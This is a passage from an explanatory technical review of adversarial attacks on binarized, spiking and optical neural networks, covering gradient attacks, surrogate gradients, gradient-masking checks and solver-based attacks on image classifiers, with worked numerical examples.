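# Adversarial attacks on spiking, binarized and optical neural networks

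## The three kinds of network and what it means to attack them

An artificial neural network is a stack of layers. Each layer multiplies its inputs by stored numbers called weights, adds up the products and passes the totals through a simple nonlinear function to the next layer. On ordinary hardware, this uses energy and often takes billions of floating-point operations for one image. Three families of network avoid most of that arithmetic. Binarized networks restrict the weights and the signals between layers to the values −1 and +1. Spiking networks send all-or-nothing pulses spread over time, roughly as nerve cells do. Optical networks compute with light. In the diffractive kind, a beam passes through several patterned sheets onto a set of detector regions, and the brightest region indicates the answer.

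All three share a weakness with ordinary networks. Researchers have known since 2013 that a very slight, well-chosen change to an input can make a network give a wrong answer. The altered input is called an adversarial example. Attackers usually find one by computing how the network's error changes with each part of the input, then changing the input to increase the error. Binarized and spiking networks contain thresholds, where that calculation breaks down. An attack can therefore fail on them even when adversarial examples exist, and much of the research is an argument about whether a given network resists adversarial examples or is just hard to differentiate.

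### One layer of each network

The binarized layer is the simplest. Under the rule in *Quantized Neural Networks* (2016), any value of zero or more becomes +1 and any negative value becomes −1. A neuron computes

y = sign(w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ)

with every weight w and every incoming signal x equal to −1 or +1. The product of two such values is +1 when they agree and −1 when they differ. If k of the n pairs agree, the sum is 2k − n, so a chip can replace the multiplications with a bitwise comparison and a count. Courbariaux, Hubara and colleagues (2016), in *Binarized Neural Networks*, ran a network for MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, 7 times faster this way than with an unoptimized routine on the same kind of graphics processor, and lost no accuracy. Memory shrinks too. Galloway, Taylor and Moussa (2017), in *Attacking Binarized Neural Networks*, put the ideal saving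 at 32 times, since one bit replaces a 32-bit number. Practical networks save less, because designers often leave some layers at full precision, as Galloway and colleagues did with their first.

A spiking neuron adds time to the threshold. The common model is the leaky integrate-and-fire neuron, which keeps a running total of its input, the membrane potential u. The total leaks away a little at each time step. When it reaches a threshold V, the neuron sends a spike and the total drops back. Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Time Is All It Takes*, write the update as

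u(t) = τ · u(t−1) · (1 − s(t−1)) + Σ wⱼ sⱼ(t) + b

s(t) = 1 if u(t) reaches V, and 0 otherwise

where τ is the fraction that survives the leak, the sum runs over spikes arriving from the previous layer, and b is a constant. The factor (1 − s(t−1)) performs the reset: after a spike it wipes out the old total. In another version, which Neftci, Mostafa and Zenke (2019), in *Surrogate Gradient Learning in Spiking Neural Networks*, set out, the spike subtracts the threshold from the potential.

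For example, with τ = 0.5, a threshold of 1 and a steady input of 0.6 per step, the potential goes 0.6, 0.9, 1.05, and the neuron spikes at the third step. With an input of 0.58, the third value is 1.015 and the neuron still spikes at that step. With 0.57, the third value is 0.9975, just below the threshold, so the neuron spikes at the fourth step instead. A small change in the input usually has no effect, but occasionally it moves a spike.

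Spiking networks are said to use less energy because an incoming spike is 0 or 1, so the neuron only adds weights and never multiplies, and because a neuron that receives no spikes has little to do. A still image can enter the network unchanged at every step, or each pixel can fire at random with a probability equal to its brightness. Input can also come from an event camera, a sensor that reports brightness changes at single pixels and when they occur. Software usually sorts these events into short time bins, which record either the number of events or only whether any occurred.

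A diffractive network has no threshold between its layers at all. Lin, Rivenson and colleagues (2018), in *All-Optical Machine Learning Using Diffractive Deep Neural Networks*, treated each point on a transparent sheet as a neuron. A light wave arrives there with an amplitude and a phase, which is its position within the cycle of the wave. The point multiplies the wave by a transmission coefficient a · exp(jφ), where j is the imaginary unit. In a phase-only sheet the amplitude factor a stays at about 1, and the delay φ is the number that training adjusts. The point then acts as a new source, and its wave reaches a place on the next sheet, at distance r, multiplied by

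(d / r²) · (1/(2πr) + 1/(jλ)) · exp(2πjr/λ)

where d is the gap between the sheets and λ the wavelength. Waves from all points add up there. Two equal waves of amplitude 1 that arrive in step give an intensity of 4; half a cycle apart, they give 0. By setting the delays, training steers the light of a handwritten 3 towards the detector region for "3". The passage through the sheets is a linear operation on the light wave, although the same group noted in its *Response to Comment on "All-optical machine learning using diffractive deep neural networks"* (2018) that nonlinear materials could change this.

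Lin and colleagues trained five such sheets on a computer with about 55,000 MNIST digits and reached 91.75% accuracy on 10,000 test digits in simulation. They then 3D-printed the sheets, each 8 cm square, and shone terahertz radiation through them. They tested the device on 50 printed digits that the simulation had classified correctly, and it agreed with the simulation on 88% of them. This gap also matters to an attacker, who would normally compute an attack on the simulated device, because printing errors and misalignment could make the attack fail on the physical one. The design is attractive because the finished sheets are passive. They need a light source and detectors, and the computation takes as long as the light takes to cross them. Each printed sheet absorbed about 51% of the power on average, which leaves roughly 3% after five sheets, though the researchers expected better materials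 to reduce this loss.

The three kinds of network differ in how close they are to practical use. In *Roadmap on Neuromorphic Photonics*, Brunner, Shastri and colleagues (2025) still described brain-inspired computing with light as "a primarily academic pursuit". Yu and colleagues (2026) describe spiking networks as running on dedicated low-power processors, often with input from an event camera, and regard them as practical for real-time perception, but their own experiments use research benchmarks. Binarized networks are intended for small embedded devices with little memory and no graphics processor. Galloway and colleagues (2017) pointed out that owners and strangers can therefore take such devices apart, copy the weights and study them at leisure.

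### Adversarial examples and their budgets

*On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) gives the usual definition. For a natural input x, an altered input x′ is an adversarial example if the network misclassifies x′ and the distance between the two inputs is at most some small ε, called the perturbation budget. The definition assumes that a small enough change does not alter the true answer.

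Whether a change counts as small depends on how it is measured, and three norms are common. The L∞ norm is the largest change to any single pixel. The L2 norm is the straight-line distance, the square root of the summed squares of all changes. L0 counts the pixels that changed, regardless of how much. An MNIST image has 784 pixels with brightness from 0 to 1. Shifting every one of them by 0.1 gives an L∞ distance of 0.1, an L2 distance of 2.8 and an L0 count of 784. Turning one black pixel white gives 1 on all three. A network that withstands the first change may fail on the second, so a robustness figure means very little without its norm and budget, the largest distance allowed. Typical L∞ budgets are 0.3 on MNIST and 0.031, about 8 of 256 brightness levels, on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes. For inputs made of zeros and ones, such as binary event grids, L0 fits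 better because values can only be flipped.

Robust accuracy is also different from attack success rate, which papers calculate in two ways. Suppose a network classifies 90 of 100 test images correctly and an attack overturns 60 of those. Robust accuracy, the share of all test inputs still classified correctly, is 30%. The attack success rate is 67% if the researchers count only images the network originally classified correctly, and 70% if they count every image that ends up wrong.

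To find adversarial examples, an attacker uses the loss, a number that measures how wrong the network's output is. Training lowers it; the attacker raises it. The gradient ∇ₓL lists the slope of the loss with respect to each pixel. The fast gradient sign method, FGSM, takes a single step:

x′ = clip(x + ε · sign(∇ₓL(f(x), y)))

Here f is the network, y is the correct label, and "clip" keeps pixels in their valid range. The formula uses the sign of the gradient because the L∞ budget limits the change to each pixel to ε. If the loss were linear in the input, the way to increase it most would be to change every pixel by the full ε, upward where the slope is positive and downward where it is negative. The loss would then rise by ε times the sum of the absolute slopes, so hundreds of invisible changes can add up to a large increase in the loss.

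Real networks curve, and one straight step may overshoot. Projected gradient descent, PGD, starts from a random point within the budget and takes many smaller steps of size α:

xₖ₊₁ = Π(xₖ + α · sign(∇ₓL(f(xₖ), y)))

After each step, the projection Π moves any pixel that differs from its original value by more than ε back within that limit. Recent work on spiking networks uses the same family of attacks. *Controllable Stochastic Quantization Encoding for Adversarially Robust Spiking Neural Networks* (2026) lists FGSM, PGD, RFGSM (FGSM preceded by a small random step) and APGD (PGD with a step size that adapts during the attack).

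### What the attacker knows, and the main defence

FGSM and PGD need the network's gradient, and therefore its weights, so they are white-box attacks, in which the attacker knows the network completely. In a black-box attack, the attacker can only submit inputs and observe outputs, which may include scores or only the chosen class. Carlini and colleagues recommend testing defences against a white-box attacker. They borrow this principle from cryptography, where a system must stay secure even when everyone knows how it works.

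Black-box attackers cannot see inside the target network, but they can attack it through a substitute. They label a set of images by querying the target, train the substitute on those labels, use the substitute's gradient to create adversarial examples and try these on the target. This works because adversarial examples often transfer from one network to another. Galloway and colleagues report that an earlier team led by Nicolas Papernot used this method to compromise models about 80% of the time on small datasets such as MNIST. Examples from single-step attacks tend to transfer better than those from long iterative ones. The method is particularly useful against networks with thresholds because the substitute can be smooth even when the target is not.

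The best-established defence is adversarial training, which generates adversarial examples during training and teaches the network to classify them correctly. In symbols, the designer looks for weights θ that solve

min over θ of the average of [ max over δ of L(f(x + δ; θ), y) ], with no entry of δ larger than ε

In practice, designers can't solve the inner maximization exactly, so they approximate it with PGD. If PGD finds only weak adversarial examples, perhaps because the gradient is poor, the network trains only on those. Protection under one norm also carries over only partly to other norms.

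### Getting a direction out of a threshold

A threshold neuron with inputs 0.4, 0.6 and 0.3 and weights +1, −1 and +1 has a weighted sum of 0.1, so it outputs +1. Raising or lowering any one input by 0.01 changes the sum to 0.09 or 0.11, and the output stays at +1. The output's slope is therefore zero, as it is everywhere except at a sum of exactly 0, where the output jumps and has no slope. Neftci and colleagues describe the same problem for the spiking threshold.

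This is worse in a deep network. Backpropagation, the procedure that computes gradients, multiplies slopes along every path from the loss back to the input, so a single zero on a path makes that path's product zero. When the whole gradient is zero, FGSM takes the sign of zero and returns the original image, and PGD stays at its random starting point.

An attacker can get around this by using a made-up slope in the backward pass. Bengio, Léonard and Courville (2013), in *Estimating or Propagating Gradients Through Stochastic Neurons for Conditional Computation*, described the straight-through estimator, which they credit to a lecture by Geoffrey Hinton. It runs the network forward with its real thresholds, then in the backward pass treats each threshold as if it copied its input, with a slope of 1. Suppose the attacker of the small neuron wants an output of −1 and sets the loss to minus the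 output. The estimated gradient is then (−1, +1, −1). One FGSM step with ε = 0.05 changes the inputs to 0.35, 0.65 and 0.25. The sum is now −0.05, so the real neuron outputs −1. The error is real even though the slope was made up, because the altered inputs go through the unaltered neuron.

The straight-through estimator gets the gradient's sign right for a single layer, but Bengio and colleagues could not guarantee this through several layers, because the substitute slopes multiply. *Understanding Straight-Through Estimator in Training Activation Quantized Neural Nets* (2019) proved that, for a small two-layer network with random Gaussian inputs, a well-chosen estimator gives a direction that reduces the loss on average, while a poor one makes training unstable near certain solutions. This is encouraging for attackers but doesn't guarantee that the estimator will work for them, because the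 proof covers gradients for weights and an attack needs gradients for inputs.

Researchers on spiking networks replace the spike's true derivative with a surrogate gradient, a smooth curve that peaks at the threshold and falls off on both sides. One popular choice has the slope 1/(1 + k·|u − V|)², where u is the neuron's potential and V is the threshold. With k = 10, a neuron whose potential lies 0.05 from the threshold gets a slope of 0.44, and one that lies 0.5 away gets 0.03. Neurons close to the threshold therefore contribute most to the attacker's gradient. Raising k narrows the range around the threshold in which the gradient passes. *Stabilizing Spiking Neuron Training* (2022) stresses that the gradient passes even when the neuron has not fired.

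In the earlier example with an input of 0.6 per step, the potential at the third step depends on all three inputs, with weights of 1, 0.5 and 0.25 because of the leak. Backpropagation through time multiplies the sum of these weights, 1.75, by the surrogate slope of 0.44, which gives about 0.77. Because this is positive, the attacker can infer that weakening the input will tend to remove the spike, as happened with an input of 0.57.

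The two tricks are closely related. *A Principled Bayesian Framework for Training Binary and Spiking Neural Networks* (2025) notes that copying the input in the backward pass is a special case of using a surrogate, in which the surrogate's curve is a straight line. The people who trained the network have usually built such a gradient already, and it can be enough for an attack. In *Robust Spiking Neural Networks Against Adversarial Attacks* (2026), for example, an undefended spiking network had 5.92% accuracy under FGSM on CIFAR-100, an image dataset with a hundred classes. But a surrogate that works well for training may not work well for an attack, and *Attacking the Spike* (2022) found that the choice of surrogate greatly changes the attack's success rate.

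### Random noise is a different test

Engineers often test a device by adding noise, and low-precision and optical hardware also produces its own. Tolerating noise is useful, but it is weak evidence that a device can resist attacks. For example, uniformly random changes of up to 0.05 per input make the small neuron give the wrong output about once in 48 tries, while the FGSM step, which stays within the same limits, does so every time.

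More inputs widen the gap. With 784 inputs and weights of ±1, changing each input by 0.05 so that every change moves the sum in the same direction shifts it by 39. Random changes of up to that size mostly cancel, typically shifting the sum by about 0.8. Galloway and colleagues remark that neural networks in general tolerate large amounts of harmless noise, so many networks that an attacker can break would pass a noise test. Carlini and colleagues give the example of a system that fails once in a billion cases. A million random trials have less than a 0.1% chance of finding a failure, whereas an attacker searches for one deliberately.

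### Gradient masking and how to spot it

Gradient masking occurs when a network has adversarial examples but its gradients are useless for finding them. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) sorts the causes into operations that have no proper derivative, randomness at test time, and gradients that vanish or explode in very deep computations. Binarized and spiking networks inherently have the first problem, even when their designers don't intend to mask gradients.

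"Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security" made the field wary of defences that mask gradients. It examined nine defences accepted at ICLR 2018 that were presented as robust to white-box attacks. Seven relied on masked gradients, and better-designed attacks broke six of those completely and one partly. The main tool was a generalised straight-through estimator, which leaves the forward pass unchanged and replaces the hard-to-differentiate operation with a smooth approximation only in the backward pass. Using the approximation in both passes made the attack much weaker or caused it to fail, because it was then aimed at a different network. Adversarial training with PGD withstood the attacks, keeping 47% accuracy on CIFAR-10 under an L∞ budget of 0.031.

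From these cases came a set of checks that later papers on spiking and binarized networks often apply:

- A many-step attack should do at least as well as a one-step attack. If FGSM beats PGD, PGD has probably got stuck.
- More steps should raise the success rate, or at least not lower it. *Gradient Masking and the Underestimated Robustness Threats of Differential Privacy* (2021) includes this in its version of the list.
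- A larger budget should raise the success rate, and an unlimited one should bring it to 100%, because the attacker could then replace the picture altogether.
- A black-box attack should not beat a white-box attack, which has all the same information and more.
- Random sampling, with 100,000 or more points inside the budget, should not turn up adversarial examples where the gradient attack found none.

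The threshold neuron fails several of these checks if the attacker uses its true derivative. FGSM never succeeds at any budget, while random sampling succeeds about 2% of the time at ε = 0.05. If the attacker uses the straight-through slope instead, FGSM no longer fails where random sampling succeeds.

Passing the list is weaker evidence than failing it. Athalye and colleagues warned that the signs might not cover every case. Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022) objected in *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security* to treating the signs as sufficient, especially for defences that inject random noise. Carlini and colleagues say the tester should also work out why existing attacks might fail on this particular network and design an attack that avoids those problems. Even if that attack fails, another might succeed. Ruling this out for a given input requires a certificate,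 a proof that no change within the budget alters the network's answer.

### Attacks on optical networks and attacks with light

"Optical adversarial attack" can mean an attack on an optical network or an attack that uses optics to fool a digital one. *Light Lies* (Kim, Kim and Song, 2021) demonstrates the second kind. It places a spatial light modulator, a display-like device that can delay light by a different amount at each pixel, between a camera lens and its image sensor, and chooses the delays by gradient-based optimization. The captured pictures looked almost unchanged, yet in simulation the accuracy of ResNet50, a standard digital image classifier, fell from 0.896 to 0.334 on 1,000 images. Random delays that degraded the pictures about as much left accuracy at 0.894. In a physical set-up with ten household objects, the attack reduced ResNet50's accuracy from 100% to zero, while defocus,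 astigmatism and spherical aberration of similar visual strength did not reduce it at all.

The network attacked in that experiment is an ordinary floating-point network on a computer. Light only delivers the perturbation, and a sensor turns it into pixels before the network classifies them. In a diffractive network, light carries out the classification, and the attacker's change passes through the trained sheets as a wave, including its phase, with no sensor in between. The ease of fooling ResNet50 through a camera lens therefore can't be used to predict how easily an attacker could fool a stack of printed sheets.

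## Gradient attacks on binarized networks

When researchers first attacked binarized networks, in 2017, FGSM fooled them much less often than it fooled ordinary networks of the same shape. Binarization therefore seemed to improve robustness as well as save memory and time. The researchers already suspected that part of this robustness was not real, and a better attack later removed nearly all of it.

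### The first measurements

Galloway and colleagues compared three versions of a small image classifier. One worked at full precision. Another used weights and activations of −1 and +1 in every layer after the first. The last used the same one-bit values but also had a small learned scale factor in its hidden layers. All three made errors on only 1% to 2% of clean MNIST digits. The team attacked the test images with FGSM, using the straight-through estimator to get a gradient past the thresholds. They also ran a black-box attack, with FGSM examples made on a smooth substitute network. The largest versions, with 256 filters in the first layer, had these robust accuracies:

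| Network | White-box FGSM, ε = 0.1 | White-box FGSM, ε = 0.3 | Transferred FGSM, ε = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full precision | 74% | 17% | 73% |
| Binarized | 89% | 78% | 39% |
| Binarized, with scale factor | 73% | 16% | 54% |

The rest of the table casts doubt on the apparent robustness of binarized networks in the middle row, where accuracy is 78%, against 17% for full precision. The network with the scale factor also computes with one-bit weights and activations, but its accuracy falls to 16%. The transferred attack also did more damage to the plain binarized network than the white-box attack did, a standard sign of gradient masking. On the other two networks, the white-box attack did far more damage than the transferred one, as expected.

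The Carlini-Wagner attack, which is stronger, gave similar results. It searches step by step for the smallest L2 change that makes the network choose a particular wrong class. After 100 steps, almost every full-precision network had zero accuracy, and the best had 1.8%. The largest plain binarized network still had 22%. Running the attack for 1,000 steps took about a hundred times longer than training the networks, and still left accuracy at about 19%.

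### Large outputs and a vanishing gradient

Galloway and colleagues traced part of this to the size of the network's outputs. The last layer of a classifier outputs one number per class, the logit, and the class with the largest logit is the answer. To compute the loss, the softmax function first turns the logits z into probabilities:

pₖ = exp(zₖ) / (exp(z₁) + exp(z₂) + … + exp(z_d))

The loss is minus the logarithm of the correct class's probability. Its derivative with respect to the logit of class k is pₖ − 1 for the correct class and pₖ for any other, where pₖ is the probability the network gives class k. Backpropagation multiplies these derivatives by those of the earlier layers to get the gradient at the pixels. If the network gives the correct class a probability of almost 1, the derivatives at the logits are all close to 0, and so is the gradient at the pixels.

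In the networks with 64 filters, the plain binarized version had logits about 4 times larger than those of the other two. Weights of ±1 produce larger sums than the trained weights of an ordinary network, which are usually small fractions.

Suppose a full-precision network has two classes, and the correct logit exceeds the other by 5. Both slopes then have size 1/(1 + e⁵), about 0.0067. Multiplying both logits by four widens the gap to 20. The network gives the same answer, but the slopes shrink to 1/(1 + e²⁰), about 2 × 10⁻⁹.

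FGSM uses only the sign of the gradient, so a tiny gradient would work as well as a large one if the computer stored it exactly. But 32-bit numbers near 1 are about 10⁻⁷ apart, so at a gap of 20, the sum 1 + 2 × 10⁻⁹ rounds to 1. The correct class then gets a probability of exactly 1 and a slope of exactly 0. The slope for the wrong class survives because the computer doesn't have to add it to 1. According to *A Fix for Softmax and Cross-Entropy* (2026), it disappears only at a gap of about 88. At a gap of 20, the attacker can therefore still find out how to raise the wrong logit but not how to lower the right one. Once both slopes are zero, FGSM has no direction to follow, as *Reliable evaluation of adversarial robustness with an ensemble of diverse parameter-free attacks* (2020) points out.

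Dividing both logits by 4 before the softmax fixes this by bringing the gap back to 5 and the slopes back to 0.0067. Dividing by a positive number doesn't change the order of the logits, so any image that fools the rescaled network also fools the original.

The same trick had already defeated defensive distillation, an earlier defence for ordinary networks. Distillation divides a network's logits by a number T, the temperature, during training and stops dividing afterwards, which makes the logits T times larger. *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2016) found that the resulting gradients often rounded to zero in 32-bit arithmetic and that dividing the logits by T restored them. *Defensive Distillation is Not Robust to Adversarial Examples* (2016) concluded that distilled networks were no more secure than networks trained normally. Galloway and colleagues recognized that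 a similar effect arises unintentionally in plain binarized networks.

### When the estimated gradient points the wrong way

Rescaling only helps if the gradient has a useful direction, and Galloway and colleagues suspected that binarized networks also lack this. The networks' outputs change in jumps, so the slope at one point may be a poor guide to what happens a short distance away. Galloway and colleagues illustrated this with tiny networks trained to compute the logical AND of two inputs. With one binarized layer, the network still learned a reasonable boundary, but its slope had sharp edges and peaks and kept changing shape during training. With twice as many hidden neurons, hardly any slope was left outside two regions, so an attacker would have had little to guide the search elsewhere.

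The straight-through estimator can give an attacker the wrong direction even in a very small network. Suppose three neurons receive the same input x and output the signs of x − 0.03, x + 0.8 and x + 0.9. The next layer subtracts the first output and adds the other two. At x = 0 the outputs are −1, +1 and +1, so the total is 3. An attacker who can change x by up to 0.05 wants to lower this total. Raising x to 0.05 changes the first output to +1 and lowers the total to 1. But the straight-through estimator gives all three neurons a slope of 1, however far they are from their thresholds, so it estimates the slope of the total as −1 + 1 + 1 = +1. The attacker therefore lowers x, which leaves the total at 3.

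The surrogate curve described earlier for spiking neurons, again with k = 10, gets this case right. It gives the nearby neuron a slope of 0.59 and the distant ones about 0.01 each, so the estimate is about −0.57 and the attacker raises x. *A Principled Bayesian Framework for Training Binary and Spiking Neural Networks* helps explain this by treating a surrogate as an approximation of the true gradient of a noisy version of the network. Noise would often flip the neuron 0.03 from its threshold but rarely the other two.

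Many binarized networks also use a cut-off, which keeps the slope of 1 only for neurons whose sum lies between −1 and +1 and sets it to zero elsewhere. *SURGE* (2026), which presents a method for training binarized networks, argues that the fixed slope gives a biased gradient, the cut-off discards information, and the errors build up from layer to layer. With the cut-off, an attacker gets no gradient through a neuron with a sum of 1.2, even if changes in earlier layers could flip it. SURGE adds a full-precision branch that supplies a better gradient and leaves the network's output unchanged. An attacker could presumably do something similar, though the paper's experiments concern training.

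### The temperature-scaled attack

Gupta and Ajanthan (2022), in *Improved Gradient based Adversarial Attacks for Quantized Networks*, tested whether the apparent robustness was real. They trained networks with binary weights, some with ordinary activations and others with binary activations. They attacked these and floating-point networks of the same designs on CIFAR-10, using 20 steps of PGD and an L∞ budget of 8 brightness levels out of 255.

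Ordinary PGD seemed to confirm the earlier finding. Under this attack, a fully binarized VGG-16, a common image classifier, kept 78% accuracy, while its floating-point counterpart kept almost none. When the attack could start from 20 random points, the binarized network still kept 59%.

Most of the checks for gradient masking, however, found signs of it. More steps did not improve the attack. Adversarial examples made on the floating-point counterpart fooled the binarized networks more often than examples made on the binarized networks themselves. Changing the budget revealed no sign of masking, which Gupta and Ajanthan attribute to PGD's random starting point. Square Attack, a random search that uses no gradients, cut the accuracy of the same VGG-16 to 17%.

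Their improved attack multiplies the logits a by a single positive number β before the softmax:

p(β) = softmax(β · a)

∇ₓL = (p(β) − y) · β · J

Here y is 1 for the correct class and 0 for the others, and J contains the derivative of every logit with respect to every pixel. The first factor vanishes when β is very large, as in the example with a gap of 20, and the whole product vanishes when β is close to zero, so the attacker needs a value in between. PGD then runs as usual with the rescaled loss.

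Gupta and Ajanthan give two ways to choose it. Network Jacobian Scaling uses the singular values of J, which measure how much the network stretches small changes in its input, and sets β to one divided by their mean. For ResNet-18, another common classifier, this mean was 35.3 with binary weights and 8.1 in floating point. The method also limits β so that the correct class's probability stays below 1 − ρ:

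β < −log(ρ / ((d − 1)(1 − ρ))) / γ

where d is the number of classes, γ is the gap between the largest and smallest logits, and ρ is 0.01 in the experiments. For two classes with a gap of 20 the limit is 0.23, close to the division by 4 above. The alternative, Hessian Norm Scaling, tries 100 values of β for each image and keeps the one that makes the gradient most sensitive to changes in the input. Both are cheap. With Jacobian scaling, one FGSM example took 0.016 seconds instead of 0.015.

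The rescaled attack left almost nothing of the robustness. These are the accuracies on CIFAR-10, with β chosen by Jacobian scaling:

| Network | No attack | PGD | Temperature-scaled PGD |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, floating point | 94.46% | 0.00% | 0.00% |
| ResNet-18, binary weights | 93.18% | 26.98% | 0.00% |
| ResNet-18, binary weights and activations | 87.67% | 8.57% | 0.03% |
| VGG-16, floating point | 93.31% | 0.04% | 0.00% |
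| VGG-16, binary weights | 91.53% | 47.32% | 0.00% |
| VGG-16, binary weights and activations | 89.69% | 78.01% | 0.01% |

The networks with only binary weights have no sign function between input and output, so jumps cannot explain why PGD failed on them. The scale of the logits can explain it. In the ResNet-18 with only binary weights, many entries of the gradient were exactly zero until the logits were scaled down. The fully binarized ResNet-18 had almost no such zeros, but rescaling helped there too, possibly because of the intermediate state described earlier, in which only the slope for the correct class has rounded to zero.

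Results with a loss function that ignores the scale of the logits support the diagnosis. With the difference-of-logits ratio, which compares logits without a softmax, PGD also reduced the accuracy of the ResNet-18 with binary weights to 0%, and it left the fully binarized one at 4.57%.

The thresholds probably still cause some trouble for attackers. Rescaled FGSM left the fully binarized networks with 16% to 26% accuracy and the floating-point ones with 6% to 10%. An unreliable gradient direction would explain this gap, since FGSM takes one long step while PGD can correct the direction over several smaller steps. Solver-based attacks search the discrete values directly instead of using gradients, but on a small MNIST network one such attack changed fewer predictions than temperature-scaled PGD.

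Networks that already control the scale of their signals don't show the effect. Binarized networks for ImageNet, a much larger image collection, usually keep their first and last layers in floating point and use scale factors in between. Gupta and Ajanthan found that ordinary FGSM and PGD fooled such networks completely. This fits the 2017 result, where a learned scale factor alone removed the advantage. *Defensive Tensorization* (2021) found binary networks easier to fool than real-valued ones.

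Adversarially trained networks resisted the attack much better. Rescaling lowered the accuracy of a ResNet-18 with binary weights only from 41.3% to 40.8%, and the floating-point version from 48.7% to 47.2%. The attack thus has little effect on a network whose robustness doesn't depend on a bad gradient.

### Random weights need averaged gradients

Galloway and colleagues also built a network that draws the weights in its third convolutional layer at random. Each of these weights keeps a real value w from training. On each run, the weight becomes +1 with probability (w + 1)/2, clipped to between 0 and 1, and −1 otherwise. A stored value of 0.2 therefore gives +1 in 60% of runs.

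This version resisted the Carlini-Wagner attack best. With 64 filters, it kept 71% accuracy after 100 steps and 38% after 1,000, while the plain binarized network of that size had 7% after 100 steps. Its error rate on clean digits was higher, at 8% instead of about 2%. The team's explanation is that the network and its gradient change at every step of the attack, so the steps don't add up to progress in any one direction.

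An attacker can deal with this by running the network several times at each step and averaging the gradients. Suppose the slope for one pixel is +1 in 60% of draws and −1 in the other 40%. Its average is +0.2, so raising the pixel increases the loss on average. A single draw points the wrong way 40% of the time, but the average of 100 draws does so only about 2% of the time. Athalye and colleagues use this method, called expectation over transformation, against randomized defences. It works because the gradient of the average loss equals the average of the gradients. Averaging does not help against a deterministic binarized network, which returns the same gradient every time, so the attacker has to add noise to smooth out the jumps. *Attacking Adversarial Defences by Smoothing the Loss Landscape* (2022) makes this distinction explicit.

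Averaging gradients over more random draws can make an attack much stronger. *DRIFT* (2025) tested this on a different randomized defence, using PGD with 5, 10 or 20 gradients averaged per step. Going from 5 to 20 lowered robust accuracy by about 19 percentage points at budgets of 4/255 to 8/255. At 8/255, 6.3 of those points came from going from 10 to 20, so even 20 draws may have been too few. The 2017 attack used a fresh draw at every step, so its 71% and 38% probably overstate the network's robustness.

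Randomness may still provide some protection. Däubener and Fischer (2022), in *How Sampling Impacts the Robustness of Stochastic Neural Networks*, show that more samples strengthen an attack but cannot fully cancel the effect of randomness, because the attacker computes the example with one set of draws and the network classifies it with another. But the transfer results of Galloway and colleagues suggest that many adversarial examples remain. After adversarial training with PGD, the random network with 64 filters classified 56% of transferred examples correctly, compared with 94.7% for the deterministic network with the scale factor.

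### Attacks of 2025 and 2026

Recent work has mostly dealt with related kinds of network and gives little reason to revise the finding. Some of it shows that saturation also affects ordinary networks. *Busting the Paper Ballot* (2025) attacked ResNet-20, a standard image classifier, allowing perturbations large enough to replace the whole image. One many-step attack still left one version of the network with 16% accuracy, when it should have left none. *Theoretical Analysis of Relative Errors in Gradient Computations for Adversarial Attacks* (Yunrui Yu, 2025) derived the logit scaling that minimizes floating-point errors, and the resulting attack outperformed attacks using several earlier loss functions on MNIST and CIFAR.

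Milder rounding doesn't seem to cause gradient masking. *AERIAL* (2026) attacked a network that interprets brain-wave recordings and whose values were rounded to 8 bits. Direct attacks left it with 22.6% accuracy and attacks transferred from the 32-bit version left it with 22.8%, so the rounded network's own gradient was about as useful as the exact one.

The closest recent attack is on weightless networks, which have no multiplications to differentiate. These networks compare each input value with a few thresholds, combine the resulting bits into addresses and look these up in a memory for each class. Coutinho, Vargas and colleagues (2026), in *Binarization as an Attack Surface in Weightless Neural Networks*, first added random noise of 0.1 per pixel to MNIST digits, which lowered one network's accuracy only from 94.80% to 94.71%. They then used simulated annealing, a guided random search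 that uses only the class scores and moves one pixel at a time just across a threshold. With an L2 budget of 3, the search fooled the network on 60% of correctly classified images when each pixel had one threshold, and on 95% when it had six. Accuracy on clean images stayed between 94.5% and 95.0%.

Coarse inputs do block some perturbations in these networks. In the MNIST test set, 81% of pixels are 0, and a change of up to 0.15 cannot move them past the lowest threshold unless each pixel has at least six thresholds. Coutinho and colleagues ran PGD on a smooth substitute model to make adversarial examples within that L∞ limit. Of the examples that fooled the substitute, only 4% also fooled the network with one threshold per pixel, and 31% fooled the one with six. An L2 budget allows larger changes to fewer pixels, so the annealing search could cross thresholds that the transferred examples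 didn't reach.

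## Attacks and proofs that search a binary network directly

Each neuron in a binarized network outputs one of two values, determined by a fixed counting rule. An attacker can therefore express the network as a finite set of logical constraints and use a general-purpose solver instead of estimating a gradient. If the solver finishes, it either returns an adversarial example or proves that none exists within the perturbation budget, which a gradient attack cannot prove.

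### The attack as an integer program

Khalil, Gupta and Dilkina (2018), in *Combinatorial Attacks on Binarized Neural Networks*, wrote the attack as a mixed-integer linear program, a set of linear inequalities in which some unknowns can take any value and others must be whole numbers. The unknowns are the change p to each pixel, each neuron's weighted sum a, and each neuron's output h, with 1 standing for +1 and 0 for −1. The solver maximizes the difference

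a(target class) − a(predicted class)

in the output layer. Every p must lie between −ε and ε, and every hidden neuron must satisfy

a ≤ U · h

a ≥ L · (1 − h)

where L and U are bounds on the sum that the neuron can reach within the budget. These two inequalities replace the sign function. If h is 0, they force a to lie between L and 0, and if h is 1, between 0 and U.

This approach handles the three neurons on which the straight-through estimator went wrong, with sums x − 0.03, x + 0.8 and x + 0.9. When x can vary between −0.05 and 0.05, the second and third sums are always positive, so the inequalities fix both outputs at 1. The first sum ranges from −0.08 to 0.02, so its output can take either value. Setting it to 1 lowers the total from 3 to 1, and the solver returns an x of at least 0.03 without using a slope.

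Solving time rises steeply with network size. At ε = 0.01 on MNIST, the solver took 27 seconds on average for a network with two hidden layers of 100 neurons, and 777 seconds for one with two layers of 200. At larger values of ε, most runs hit the 1,800-second limit and returned only the best attack found by then.

### Passing targets back through the layers

For larger networks, Khalil and colleagues split the problem into one small integer program per layer. Their algorithm, IProp, starts at the last hidden layer, where each neuron's best output is easy to work out. If a neuron has weight +1 towards the target class and −1 towards the predicted class, an output of +1 helps the attacker. If the weights are reversed, −1 helps, and if they are equal, the neuron makes no difference.

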